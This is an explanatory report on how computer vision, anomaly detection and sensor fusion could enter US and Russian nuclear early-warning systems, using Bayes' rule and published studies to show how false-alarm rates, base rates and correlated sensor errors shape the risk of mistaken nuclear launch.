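# Computer vision and anomaly detection in nuclear early warning, and the risk of false alarms

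## How nuclear warning works and where AI enters it

Nuclear early warning means detecting that another state has launched a nuclear attack, or is preparing one, in time to respond. During the Cold War, the United States and Russia built the largest warning systems from satellites, radars and command posts staffed around the clock, and both still run them. Warning is part of a wider network that connects sensors, officers, political leaders and weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American network has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon is replacing many of them and has to decide how much of the work to give to artificial intelligence.

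The two most important kinds of software are computer vision and anomaly detection. Computer vision finds and classifies objects in images, including radar and infrared images. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a place or a military force and flags departures from it. Either can produce a false alarm, which is a warning of an attack or attack preparations that are not taking place, or a miss, which is a failure to report real ones.

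### Tactical and strategic warning

Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun, usually from sensors that detect missiles in flight. Strategic warning is notice that an attack may be coming, which analysts infer from signs of preparation such as troop movements or the dispersal of missile launchers. Official usage is less consistent. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted 2011 manual from US Strategic Command, the headquarters that runs American nuclear forces. The manual defines strategic warning as notice that hostilities may be imminent, arriving minutes, hours, days or longer beforehand and probably from intelligence sources. But it also uses "strategic missile warning" for the detection of long-range missiles already in flight, which is ordinarily called tactical warning. A newer edition may have replaced the 2011 manual,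 though Hayes thinks the basic design still holds.

Tactical warning depends on two main kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within about a minute of launch, almost anywhere on Earth. They can follow the rocket only while its engine burns, and other hot or bright things can resemble a launch. The manual lists solar glare and the aurora as background noise, and jet afterburners also show up. Ground radars detect the missile later, in mid-flight, and measure its path well enough to predict where it will land. The American radars are in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, among other places. These radars cannot detect anything below their horizon, so a low-flying weapon may come into view only near the end of its flight. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper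 for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, note that hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at very high speed, can also come into view late, and that their targets are hard to predict.

Strategic warning uses different instruments. Optical imaging satellites take sharp photographs but need daylight and a clear sky. Radar imaging satellites send out their own signal, so they work at night and through cloud, but their images are grainy and take practice to interpret. Software can compare successive radar images to detect what has moved. Satellites in low orbit are over a given site for only minutes at a time, and none of them can photograph the inside of a concrete shelter. Signals intelligence, the interception of radio and other electronic emissions, can pick up an order or a sudden rise in traffic, unless the other side keeps radio silence or uses buried cables.

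According to *When Is More Actually Less?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, Cold War warning systems were meant to detect attacks, not predict them. Newer sensors and AI tools may make prediction possible. That is a bigger change than a faster radar, because predicting an attack requires judging what a government will do, which no sensor measures.

### A missile report, minute by minute

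The late Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, described the American warning sequence for a Russian attack in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). In his account, a satellite detects the exhaust plume one minute after launch and immediately sends the data to several command centres. One belongs to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches the air and space approaches to North America. By the fourth minute, the officers on watch must report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America.

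If they answer medium or high, staff spend the next five minutes getting the president and any advisers they can reach onto a call. At about minute 9, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses. The ground radars detect the missiles and the warning teams confirm the attack only between minutes 10 and 15. The president deliberates until about minute 17. An order goes out to the crews by minute 20, land-based missiles leave their silos from minute 22, and the first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30.

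The radar step exists because of a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, to confirm an attack. Sunlight that triggers a false alarm in a heat sensor will not produce a radar echo, and a radar fault will not produce a heat plume. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, describes this rule as one of three checks. The other two are human analysts, who weigh the data against the international situation, and a conference of officers, who compare independent sources. The study lists the two-sensor test ahead of the conference, but in Blair's timeline the president is already on the phone, with options to consider, before radar has detected anything. If Blair has the order right, dual phenomenology helps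 prevent a false finding that an attack is under way, but does much less to prevent a mistaken first call to the president, which rests on the infrared report and the officers' judgement of it.

Estimates of how much time the president would have to decide vary. Blair estimates about seven minutes between the briefing and the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who put it at under ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best, after subtracting the time officers need to rule out a false alarm and launch the missiles. Hruby and Miller give about 15 minutes for a long-range missile attack, presumably because they count more of the process. All these figures describe a large strike in which the president wants to fire land-based missiles before they are hit. Chambers and colleagues stress that successive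 administrations have had a policy of not relying on that option, since submarines at sea would survive, and that a president can always wait.

Russia arranges the chain differently. Hruby and Miller write that an automated alert goes to the leadership while a human operator reports through a separate channel and can argue that the alert is an error and should be blocked. China has not disclosed how its process works.

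### A movement report, over hours and days

Strategic warning has no timeline like Blair's, so the example here is invented. Suppose a satellite photographs the garrison of a missile regiment at ten in the morning. The regiment has mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire a missile and can leave their base to hide. In the early afternoon, an analyst sees that most of the launchers are gone. The analyst checks the regiment's pattern of life, the record of normal activity used to judge what is unusual. It shows that a third of the launchers usually go out for a few days each month, but the analyst finds no record of most of them leaving at once.

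That evening, radar satellite images show two neighbouring garrisons half empty. Signals intelligence shows less radio traffic than usual, which could mean that the forces are moving under radio silence or that they are on leave. By the next morning the analysts have written an assessment, with a stated level of confidence, for military commands and the leader's staff. Officials meet on the second day. In Washington they would probably meet in the committees of the National Security Council, which Chambers and colleagues describe as the usual forum when there is time to deliberate. Someone proposes raising alert status, the declared readiness of forces, including how quickly they could use nuclear weapons. For the United States that could mean sending more missile submarines to sea and making bombers harder to destroy on the ground.

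No one has detected an attack. The second satellite confirmed that the garrisons were emptying but could not show why. Dual phenomenology works for missiles because the question is physical, namely whether something is flying towards the country. An exercise and a mobilisation can put the same vehicles on the same roads, and radar, optical and heat images will agree in either case. Extra sensors therefore reduce errors about what moved, but analysts need other ways to catch errors about what the movement means, such as intercepted orders, diplomatic contacts or waiting. They have time to wait here, which they would not have nine minutes into a missile warning.

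### What the software does

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) distinguishes two ways of building such software. In a rule-based system, engineers write the conditions for reporting a launch, such as how hot an object must be and how fast it must be climbing. In machine learning, an algorithm repeatedly processes a large set of examples to find statistical patterns associated with the right answers. The program stores these patterns as numbers called parameters and applies them to new data.

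Image classifiers usually use machine learning. To train one to recognise mobile launchers, people collect thousands of pictures and label each one as, for example, a launcher, a fuel truck or an empty road. The program predicts a label for each picture, and a training procedure compares the prediction with the correct label and adjusts the program's parameters slightly to improve it. After many rounds, the program can take a new picture and return a score, say 0.83 for "launcher". The score measures how closely the picture resembles the launchers in the training set. It can be treated as a probability only if someone has checked the program's scores against real outcomes.

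Somebody then has to choose a detection threshold, the score above which the software reports an object. Imagine 1,000 vehicles of which 20 are launchers. With the threshold at 0.9 the software might report 12 of the launchers and 3 ordinary lorries. Lower it to 0.5 and it might report 18 launchers and 60 lorries. The misses have fallen from 8 to 2 and the false alarms have gone from 3 to 60, with no change at all in the program. (The numbers are made up, but the direction of the trade is general. How much any one report is worth depends also on the base rate, how often launchers turn up in the first place.)

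Missile warning already involves a choice between speed and certainty. According to the 2011 manual quoted by Hayes, the rate of erroneous reports is adjustable but "can never be eliminated". American commanders set it differently for different users. Troops near a battlefield may have only a few minutes before a short-range missile lands, so their warning system favours speed and accepts more false reports. Warning of an attack on North America must be "unambiguous", in the manual's term. The same infrared satellites supply data for both kinds of warning. Operators of the battlefield system must normally take two separate actions to release a report, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one.

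An anomaly detector needs no pictures of war preparations, which is a large part of its appeal, since hardly any exist. It needs a long run of ordinary days. Take a garrison where satellite images over a year show 40 vehicles on an average day, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 5. If today's image shows 8, the detector computes

(8 − 40) / 5 = −6.4

and reports a count 6.4 standard deviations below normal. An operator who has set the threshold at 3 gets a flag. More elaborate detectors replace the vehicle count with hundreds of measurements, or predict what the next image should look like and score the difference, but the logic is the same. The flag means "unusual" and nothing more. A flood, a public holiday or a parade rehearsal would set it off too. There is a matching way to miss: an army that empties the garrison every month makes emptiness part of the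 normal pattern, and the detector will stay quiet in the month when it matters.

Both kinds of software are vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, which makes its error rates unreliable. New camouflage, snow or a different satellite can cause it. A June 2020 SIPRI report described AI systems at the time as brittle, meaning reliable only for the tasks and surroundings they were designed for. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) applies this to nuclear crises. Very little data from such crises exists, so a model has to learn from peacetime or other kinds of crises, and it may misread the signals in a nuclear one.

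### Where it can enter the chain

In tactical warning, machine learning is most likely to be used early on, when raw detections are turned into missile tracks. SIPRI reports that missile-warning systems already use rules-based programs at this stage to identify a launch and its trajectory before passing the result to human operators. A learned filter could go further by discarding tracks that do not move like missiles. Hruby and Miller suggest it could also compare a new infrared signature with those of earlier launches from the same place to judge whether the report is credible. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds that software could look for odd patterns in the sensor readings themselves to warn operators that the equipment is failing. All of these uses would reduce false alarms if they worked, but a filter that discarded too much would miss real missiles.

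In strategic warning, software can do two jobs before an analyst forms any view. A classifier marks the objects in images that look like launchers, and an anomaly detector compares the counts with the normal pattern of activity. Looking for deviations from routine is an older practice than this technology. According to Chambers and colleagues, American watch teams followed the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day during the Cold War and could spot deviations from it. That capability has since declined. Chambers and colleagues want it rebuilt under the name "pre-tactical warning", and anomaly detection is an obvious way to do that with fewer people.

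The last place AI enters is sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one assessment. Hensley, Caviness and colleagues (2015) argued in *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* that defending the American homeland requires fusing strategic and tactical indications. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Defense Department has asked industry for software that would merge radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores.

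Fusion can also let an error in one kind of warning reinforce an error in the other. Hruby and Miller describe a possible arrangement in which a satellite detects a launch from a site where software has already noticed preparations. Because the two observations fit, the alert could go out before any radar confirmed it. This would give leaders the most time, and officers could correct the alert afterwards if the radar disagreed. But if the "preparations" were an exercise and the "launch" was sunlight, the first mistake would make the second more credible, and the leader would hear a confident report that no second physical sensor had checked. Dual phenomenology is valuable because the sensors are independent. A fusion program that interprets one sensor's data in light of another's can remove that independence without anyone having decided to drop the rule.

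Using AI in nuclear warning is different from automated launch, in which a machine would fire nuclear weapons without a human order. Hruby and Miller treat the two separately, calling automated launch highly risky and saying states should avoid it, while being much more open to AI in warning. A government can leave the launch decision entirely to humans and still have software assemble most of the information they use to make it.

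### The case for using it

The strongest argument for using AI seems to be the volume of data, since a threat can go unnoticed if nobody opens the image that shows it. According to CSIS, small satellites and better sensors send down more images than people can look at, and the volume keeps growing. SIPRI notes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency responsible for satellite imagery, plans to spend heavily on labelling data so that machines can take over part of the analysis. The workload in missile warning also surges during wars. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missile launches on a quiet shift at the Colorado base that runs the infrared satellites, compared with hundreds in a single day during recent wars.

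The other argument for AI, made by Messmer, is that a model that recognises patterns faster than people could give leaders more time to think and to calm a crisis. This is persuasive for strategic warning, where noticing a sign earlier can gain days, but much weaker for tactical warning. Chambers and colleagues point out that missile flight time sets the limit, so even perfect detection "would buy only additional seconds or minutes". They suggest that the United States could prioritise reducing false alarms over faster warning. A few extra minutes could still let a president escape a strike aimed at the capital, and Hruby and Miller expect a real gain against hypersonic weapons, which ground radars detect late.

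The time argument is strongest for strategic warning, where confirmation is hardest to get. Chambers and colleagues see the danger that officials will "read too much into adversary actions", but consider it manageable because strategic warning is supposed to prompt planning and discussion, and a false alarm that leads to a few extra meetings does little harm. That seems right if meetings are the only result, but a false alarm could also lead to a raised alert status, which the other side could detect with its own satellites.

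Agahi has a different doubt, that software may be good at detecting a launch but poor at judging whether it is a threat, because that judgment depends on political and military context the system may not have. This matters for deciding how far along the warning chain to use software, but it is a weak objection to a program that only counts lorries.

### What is secret

Governments classify most of what an outsider would need to settle these questions. SIPRI calls public information on plans for AI in nuclear systems severely limited and infers what it can from the wider defence field. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that AI might already be in development or limited use for some early-warning functions. As an example, they cited reports that NORAD was helping to create Pathfinder, a system that would fuse data from military, commercial and government sensors. In the American manual that Hayes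 obtained, the censor removed the ten measures the command uses to grade its battlefield warnings and the exact method of reporting if both main processing sites fail. Hayes found no current public count of how many events the system detects and dismisses each day. Without one, outsiders cannot work out the system's current false-alarm rate or tell whether new software has made it better or worse.

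## What probability theory says about alarms for rare attacks

Outsiders who don't know a warning system's real false-alarm rate can still work out how much a given rate would matter. They can use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It shows that even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if the event it looks for almost never happens.

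### How often an alarm is real

Bayes' rule needs three numbers. The base rate, p, is the chance that an attack begins in a given period, before anyone has looked at a sensor. The detection rate, d, is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance of an alarm if there is none. The chance that an alarm is real is then

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The numerator is the chance of a real alarm, and the denominator is the chance of any alarm, real or false.

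Take an invented satellite, and let the period be one day. It detects 99% of attacks, so d = 0.99. On a day without an attack it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm, which works out at one false alarm every 27 years or so. Suppose that in calm times the chance of an attack is one in a million per day. Then

(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

and an alarm is real about 1% of the time. The satellite is very good, but attacks are so rare that it still raises about a hundred false alarms for every real one. Now suppose a severe crisis in which the chance of an attack is one in a thousand per day. The same alarm from the same satellite is real about 91% of the time.

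The alarm's credibility depends on how p compares with f, and a crisis can raise both. The 91% assumes that only p has risen. But in a crisis more jets would be flying on afterburner, both sides might be moving or testing missiles, and commanders might have lowered their detection thresholds. If f rises to 1 in 100, the alarm is real only about 9% of the time. An officer who allowed for the higher p but not the higher f would think the alarm ten times as credible as it is.

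The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by d/f, the likelihood ratio. For the satellite in calm times, this ratio is 0.99/0.0001, or 9,900. An alarm therefore turns odds of one to a million into roughly one to a hundred.

Any observation has a likelihood ratio, including the absence of a signal. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied this reasoning to the weeks before Pearl Harbor. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was highly informative, but that analysts at the time misread it. An analyst today who noticed a missile garrison go quiet would want to know how much more often garrisons go quiet before an attack than before a holiday. That ratio is much easier to estimate after an attack, when analysts know which silence mattered.

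### What a second sensor adds

If a radar has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the satellite, and their errors are independent, the chance that both give a false alarm on the same day is 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100 million. In calm times, an alarm from both sensors is then real about 99% of the time, compared with 1% for an alarm from the satellite alone. This is a strong mathematical argument for dual phenomenology.

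It depends almost entirely on independence. Suppose instead that some of the satellite's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the radar.

| Share of the satellite's false alarms that the radar repeats | Chance that a double alarm is real, in calm times |
|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |

In the last row the radar multiplies the odds of an attack by about 10, where an independent radar would have multiplied them by 9,900. Requiring the two alarms to fall within minutes of each other would make chance coincidences even rarer, but would do little about a common cause, because it sets off both sensors together. Testing would probably not reveal the problem, because even in the last row a double false alarm happens only about once in 270 years. Fifty years without one would be unsurprising.

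Infrared satellites and radars share few physical causes of error, but software can add more shared causes. If one program processes the data from both, one bug can corrupt both. If engineers train two classifiers on the same simulated launches, both may mislabel a new type of space rocket as a missile, even though the satellite and the radar each detected a real rocket. Fusion can also link the sensors' false reports, even when neither sensor malfunctions. For example, a program might lower the radar's detection threshold whenever the satellite reports a launch, to find the missile sooner. After a false satellite report, the chance of a false radar report might then rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the value in the bottom row of the table.

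An opponent could also cause a shared error on purpose. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that specially altered inputs could make the neural networks then in wide use confidently misidentify what they were shown, and that nobody had a full remedy. If the satellite's and radar's classifiers share a weakness, fooling both may take little more work than fooling one. Shared equipment can also cause shared errors. Hayes points out that the American battlefield and strategic warning systems share ground stations, so a misconfigured station could feed errors into both.

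Officers can lose the independence of their evidence without any AI. Blair, whom Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence report of an attack. International tension plus one satellite false alarm could therefore have been enough for such a report. In Bayes' rule, tension may well justify a higher p, but it is not a separate observation of missiles. With the invented satellite, tension plus one alarm means a 91% chance of attack if the crisis has not changed f and 9% if it has. The two-source rule produces a high-confidence report in both cases.

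Blair also reported that NORAD treated an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive indication of attack, because it worried about sabotage. Under that rule, if a software fault had blinded one sensor and produced a false launch detection on another, the outage would have counted as confirmation of the launch.

### Where to set the threshold

In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them launchers, lowering the threshold found six more launchers and added 57 false reports. The change is worthwhile if missing a launcher is at least 9.5 times as bad as wrongly reporting a lorry. If only two of the 1,000 vehicles were launchers, the same change would find 0.6 more launchers on average and add 58 false reports, so a miss would have to be almost 100 times as bad to justify it. The best threshold therefore depends on the base rate and on how bad each type of error is,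 neither of which is a property of the software.

In general, the expected cost is lowest if a commander acts only when the likelihood ratio of the evidence is greater than

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

In calm times, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the evidence has to be about a million times likelier under an attack than without one, far above the satellite's ratio of 9,900. But if a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio drops to about 1,000, and the commander should act on the satellite's alarm even though it has a 99% chance of being false. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* fits probability curves to records of past combat deaths and finds that wars with nuclear-scale deaths pose a growing risk even as their probability falls, so the size of a war matters here as well as its likelihood.

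Whether to act on an alarm that is 99% likely to be false depends on the action. In the American procedure that Barrett and colleagues describe, a report from one sensor system led to a missile display conference, where operators investigated it. Corroboration from a second system led to a threat assessment conference. Only a high-confidence assessment led to a missile attack conference, which brought in the president. A false alarm does little harm in the early steps, so a low threshold suits them. Between 1977 and 1983, NORAD held 999 missile display conferences and six threat assessment conferences, and no American missile attack conference is publicly known.

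In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) argued that reducing the risk of a mistaken counterstrike must increase the risk of failing to answer a real attack, and vice versa. This is true when the system and the amount of evidence are fixed, but a better sensor or more time can reduce both risks.

In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the analyst revises the probabilities in each period, projects how the crisis may develop, and either issues an alert or waits for the next signal. Waiting brings information but uses up the lead time required for the response plan, and a warning that comes too late counts as a miss. They set the cost of an alert at a fixed sum, such as the value of lost training, which seems reasonable for a naval base in 1941. For a nuclear alert, a fixed sum would leave out the other side's response, which may be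 the greatest harm.

People disagree about how much harm a missed attack or a false alarm would do in nuclear war. Launching a country's own missiles would not stop the incoming ones, so the harm from a miss is the difference between retaliating before the warheads land and retaliating afterwards. For a country with submarines safely at sea, that difference may be small. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that keeping missiles ready for rapid launch significantly raises the risk of a mistaken attack and brings no appreciable security benefit. If so, almost no sensor report could justify a launch.

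A government that expects to lose its weapons or command posts in a first strike will weight a missed attack much more heavily. Horowitz and colleagues expect such states to be the most willing to tolerate risky automation. Two governments could rationally set different alarm thresholds on the same software. The formula also handles deterrence badly. If visible readiness to launch discourages attacks, the probability of attack, p, depends on the threshold, so a government can't find the best threshold by holding p fixed.

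Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, kept these value judgements separate from the engineering. They compared four launch policies, ranging from waiting for impact to launching on warning, and set out how to compute the chances of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond under each. Sensor data cannot determine which policy to choose, because the choice also depends on how much extra risk of an accidental war is acceptable to avoid a failed retaliation.

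### Models of accidental nuclear war

A few researchers have combined false-alarm data with assumptions about how leaders would behave to estimate the risk of starting a war by mistake. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the sequence from a strategic alarm to a launch during a major crisis. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real one unless they adopted launch on warning. Writers define this term differently. Barrett and colleagues use it for a policy that allows leaders to consider a launch based on one kind of sensor, and "launch under attack" for a policy that requires both satellite and radar.

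Using NORAD's data, Wallace and colleagues estimated that under launch on warning, there would be about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis. They did not estimate how often such crises happen. If one happens every fifty years, the chance of such an alarm is about 1% a year. The chance of war from such alarms would be that high only if every one led to a launch.

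Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every missile display conference as a false alarm and assuming automatic retaliation if a conference ran too long. Marsh objected that the model overlooked the people in the process, and that the number of conferences could rise for harmless reasons, such as more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests or new rules about when to hold one. The criticism seems right, but it changes the conclusion less than one might expect, because Marsh also found accidental war significantly more likely under launch on warning than under launch under attack, where it was not very probable.

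Barrett and colleagues built a more complete model around a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that can lead to a disaster. In the main branch, a mistaken launch happens only if a serious false alarm leads to a missile attack conference and a leader then decides to fire. The model treats false alarms as a Poisson process, in which events occur at random but at a constant average rate. It has separate branches for calm periods and crises because the researchers assume that both countries require evidence from two kinds of sensor in calm times but only one in a crisis. They also assume that, during a crisis, an alarm that operators fail to resolve in time can count as a sign of attack.

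Time has a large effect on the crisis branch. If operators need y minutes on average to dismiss a false alarm, the share still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y). Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of y and takes its decision times from Wallace and colleagues. For a Russian leader facing apparent land-based missiles under launch on warning, the most likely decision time is 16 minutes, which leaves about 1% of alarms unresolved. For an American leader facing apparent submarine-launched missiles, it is 3.25 minutes, which leaves about 40%. Software that cut the average resolution time from 3.5 minutes to 2 would reduce that 40% to about 20%, so in this model an AI tool could lower the risk without preventing any false alarms.

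The other inputs rest on little evidence. Barrett and colleagues put the chance of a US-Russian crisis at between 0 and 6% a year, with 2% most likely. They get the 2% by counting the Cuban Missile Crisis as the only one in fifty years. For false alarms, they use the American conference counts from 1977 to 1983 and assume that Russian rates are similar and that neither country's rate has changed much since. They then drew random values from these ranges 10,000 times. The table gives the resulting chance per year that the United States or Russia launches in response to a false alarm.

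| Assumption | Median | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm times or in a crisis | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

On the first assumption, about half the risk comes from calm periods because there are far more calm days, even though a mistaken launch is less likely on any one of them.

The least certain input is probably the chance that a leader would launch on a false alarm. No leader ever has, so Barrett and colleagues use a formula for events that have never happened. It treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible at first, then adjusts for the cases observed. After n cases without a launch, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). They count one case in calm times, Russia's 1995 alarm over a Norwegian research rocket, and none in a crisis, so the average chance of a launch is one in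 three in calm times and one in two in a crisis. It is hard to believe that a president in peacetime would start a nuclear war on one in three convincing false alarms. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their methods probably overestimate some inputs, but add that the total could still be too low because the model leaves out many ways a system can fail.

Barrett and colleagues found that, under the same formula, halving the false-alarm rate would cut the estimated risk by less than half. With fewer past alarms on record, there is less evidence that officers screen them out, so the formula gives each new alarm a higher chance of reaching the president. This effect results partly from the method, and it could make software that reduces false alarms look less useful than it is.

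Comparisons between policies look more reliable than the totals. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to decide, and the median estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) later extended the work to 14 scenarios, in which false alarms are only part of the risk.

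### The missing base rate

These models estimate how often a warning system might cause a war. Bayes' rule uses a different number, p, the chance that a real attack is under way. The two are related because an attack launched by mistake is still a real attack on the country it hits, so each side's false alarms add to the other side's base rate.

We can learn little about p from history beyond ruling out high values. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war rule out, with 95% confidence, a yearly probability above 8%. By the same method, it would take about 8,200 years without an attack of any kind to show that the daily chance of one is no higher than the one in a million in the satellite example.

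Experts can break the path to war into steps and estimate the probability of each one. Hellman recommends this approach in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* for catastrophes that have never happened, but warns that methods from nuclear power and spaceflight are hard to transfer to deterrence. Some of the resulting estimates look similar. Hellman's rough figure for a US-Russian nuclear war from any cause is 1% a year. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2018) puts the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50%, equivalent to slightly over 1% a year.

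This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates, like readings from two sensors with a common fault, are not independent. Both draw on the same few decades of history, and Barrett and colleagues, whose median is also close to 1%, took their crisis rate from Hellman. Guesses made without a model vary more. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that people put the yearly chance of humanity wiping itself out at 0.01%, 1%, or higher.

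Even a yearly average would not be enough, because a watch officer needs p and f for that particular night, and the only long record of false alarms comes from peacetime. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats such probabilities as degrees of belief and calls them "fuzzy" because there may be so little evidence behind them.

Engineers can still measure improvements without knowing p. If a new filter halves f and leaves d unchanged, it doubles the odds that an alarm is real, whatever the odds were before. A single confidence figure, which the Pentagon has asked for in its planned alerts, can mislead because it always has some base rate built into it. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of launches and harmless events, and it reports a launch with 99% confidence. That figure may be accurate for the training set, where half of all events were launches.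 But if only one event in a million is a launch, the same evidence means the chance of a real launch is about 1 in 10,000.

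## Tests of computer vision on military vehicles and sites

Researchers usually test image software on sets of pictures in which the target object is common, but in a real search it is rare. Their two main measures are recall and precision. Recall is the share of real objects that the software finds, which is the detection rate d in Bayes' rule. Precision is the share of the software's reports that are correct.

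### The search for missile sites in China

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) is still unusually informative because the researchers, at the University of Missouri, counted every false detection over a large area of real land. They searched for the fixed positions from which air-defence crews fire at aircraft. These sites typically have four to six launch pads in a ring or half-ring, and the team only included sites less than about 250 metres across. They had only 94 training pictures of Chinese sites outside the search area, and produced almost 900,000 training examples by rotating, flipping and shifting them. Their best network had an average accuracy of 98.2% on sites held back from training.

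They then ran it over 88,643 km² of south-eastern China, which contained 16 sites. The network examined 19.7 million overlapping squares and flagged 9,278 of them with at least 99% confidence. Another program merged neighbouring flags into 2,079 candidate locations, of which 15 were real sites. It discarded the sixteenth site, which the network had flagged with 99.999% confidence but in only one square, because it treated isolated flags as noise. The candidate list had a recall of 94% and a precision of 0.7%.

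That left 2,064 false candidates for people to rule out. Four novices went through the list in 42 minutes on average, while three people with more experience took an average of 60 hours to search the area by eye. Both groups found roughly 85% of the sites, and about 95% of their reports were correct. The software saved a great deal of time but did not improve accuracy.

*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) searched the same area with a newer network, which found all 16 sites but also made 338 false detections. The team then trained separate detectors for the parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, and used them to check each candidate. This reduced the false detections to 39 with every real site kept, or to 11 with one real site lost.

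To see what such rates would mean for strategic warning, suppose a missile division can disperse its launchers anywhere in a zone of 10,000 km², a square 100 km on a side. (The size is an assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic.) The 39 false detections came from 88,643 km² of land, so

39 / 88,643 ≈ 0.00044 false detections per km²

0.00044 × 10,000 ≈ 4.4 false detections in the zone

| Version of the search | Real sites found, of 16 | False detections | Precision | False detections per 10,000 km² |
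|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network | 15 | 2,064 | 0.7% | 233 |
| 2020 network | 16 | 338 | 4.5% | 38 |
| 2020 network with check for parts, no site lost | 16 | 39 | 29% | 4.4 |
| 2020 network with check for parts, one site lost | 15 | 11 | 58% | 1.2 |

(The rates that Cannaday and colleagues publish are about a fifth lower, apparently because they divide by the whole area, including the sea.)

An analyst could clear four or five false detections in minutes, but that number is probably too low. The team tried more than 200 combinations of parts and methods on the same 16 sites and reported the best ones, and combinations chosen this way usually do worse on new sites.

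The bigger difficulty is that a launcher is one vehicle among many, so it is much harder to find than a launch site, which is a large, fixed pattern of earth and concrete. Cannaday and colleagues trained a detector for the vehicles that carry air-defence missiles. In tests it recognised 99.7% of them and wrongly flagged 0.62% of the squares that had none. But the team ran it only where the main network had already found a candidate site. The detector takes squares 32 metres on a side, and the imaginary zone contains about 9.8 million of them. At the tested error rate, it would wrongly flag about 60,000.

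Real countryside probably produces fewer false alarms than the test pictures. In 2017 the network's false-alarm rate was 1.6% in tests at the 99% confidence setting, but in the real search it flagged only 0.05% of squares, a rate about 34 times lower. The same reduction would still leave about 1,800 lorries, sheds and other objects wrongly reported as launchers. If the zone held 30 real launchers and the software found them all, about one report in 60 would be correct.

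### Newer models

Much of the recent work uses vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. A user can ask about any object without first training a detector for it. Köksal and Alatan (2025), in *MilChat*, asked such models to describe satellite images and counted a detection whenever the description contained "military", "missile" or "silo". Their own small model, trained on air-defence missile sites, detected the sites in 81% of 203 images. OpenAI's general model GPT-4o detected them in 32%, and its reasoning model o1 in 13%.

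The test was deliberately hard for general models. Qwen2-VL, a large general model, had already failed to describe 188 of the 203 images as military. Its results also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Köksal and Alatan asked it for an open description, it identified 101 of their 318 site images as military, compared with 245 when they asked directly whether the picture showed a military area. They do not report how often the direct question produced a wrong "yes" for a civilian scene, which anyone using the model for warning would need to know.

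The paper gives its own model's precision as 98%, but this is the share of 100 civilian images that the model left unflagged, which means a false-alarm rate of 2%. If one image in 1,000 showed a missile site, then by Bayes' rule about 4% of the model's reports would be correct. The civilian images came from in and around cities, so the false-alarm rate could be different in remote areas.

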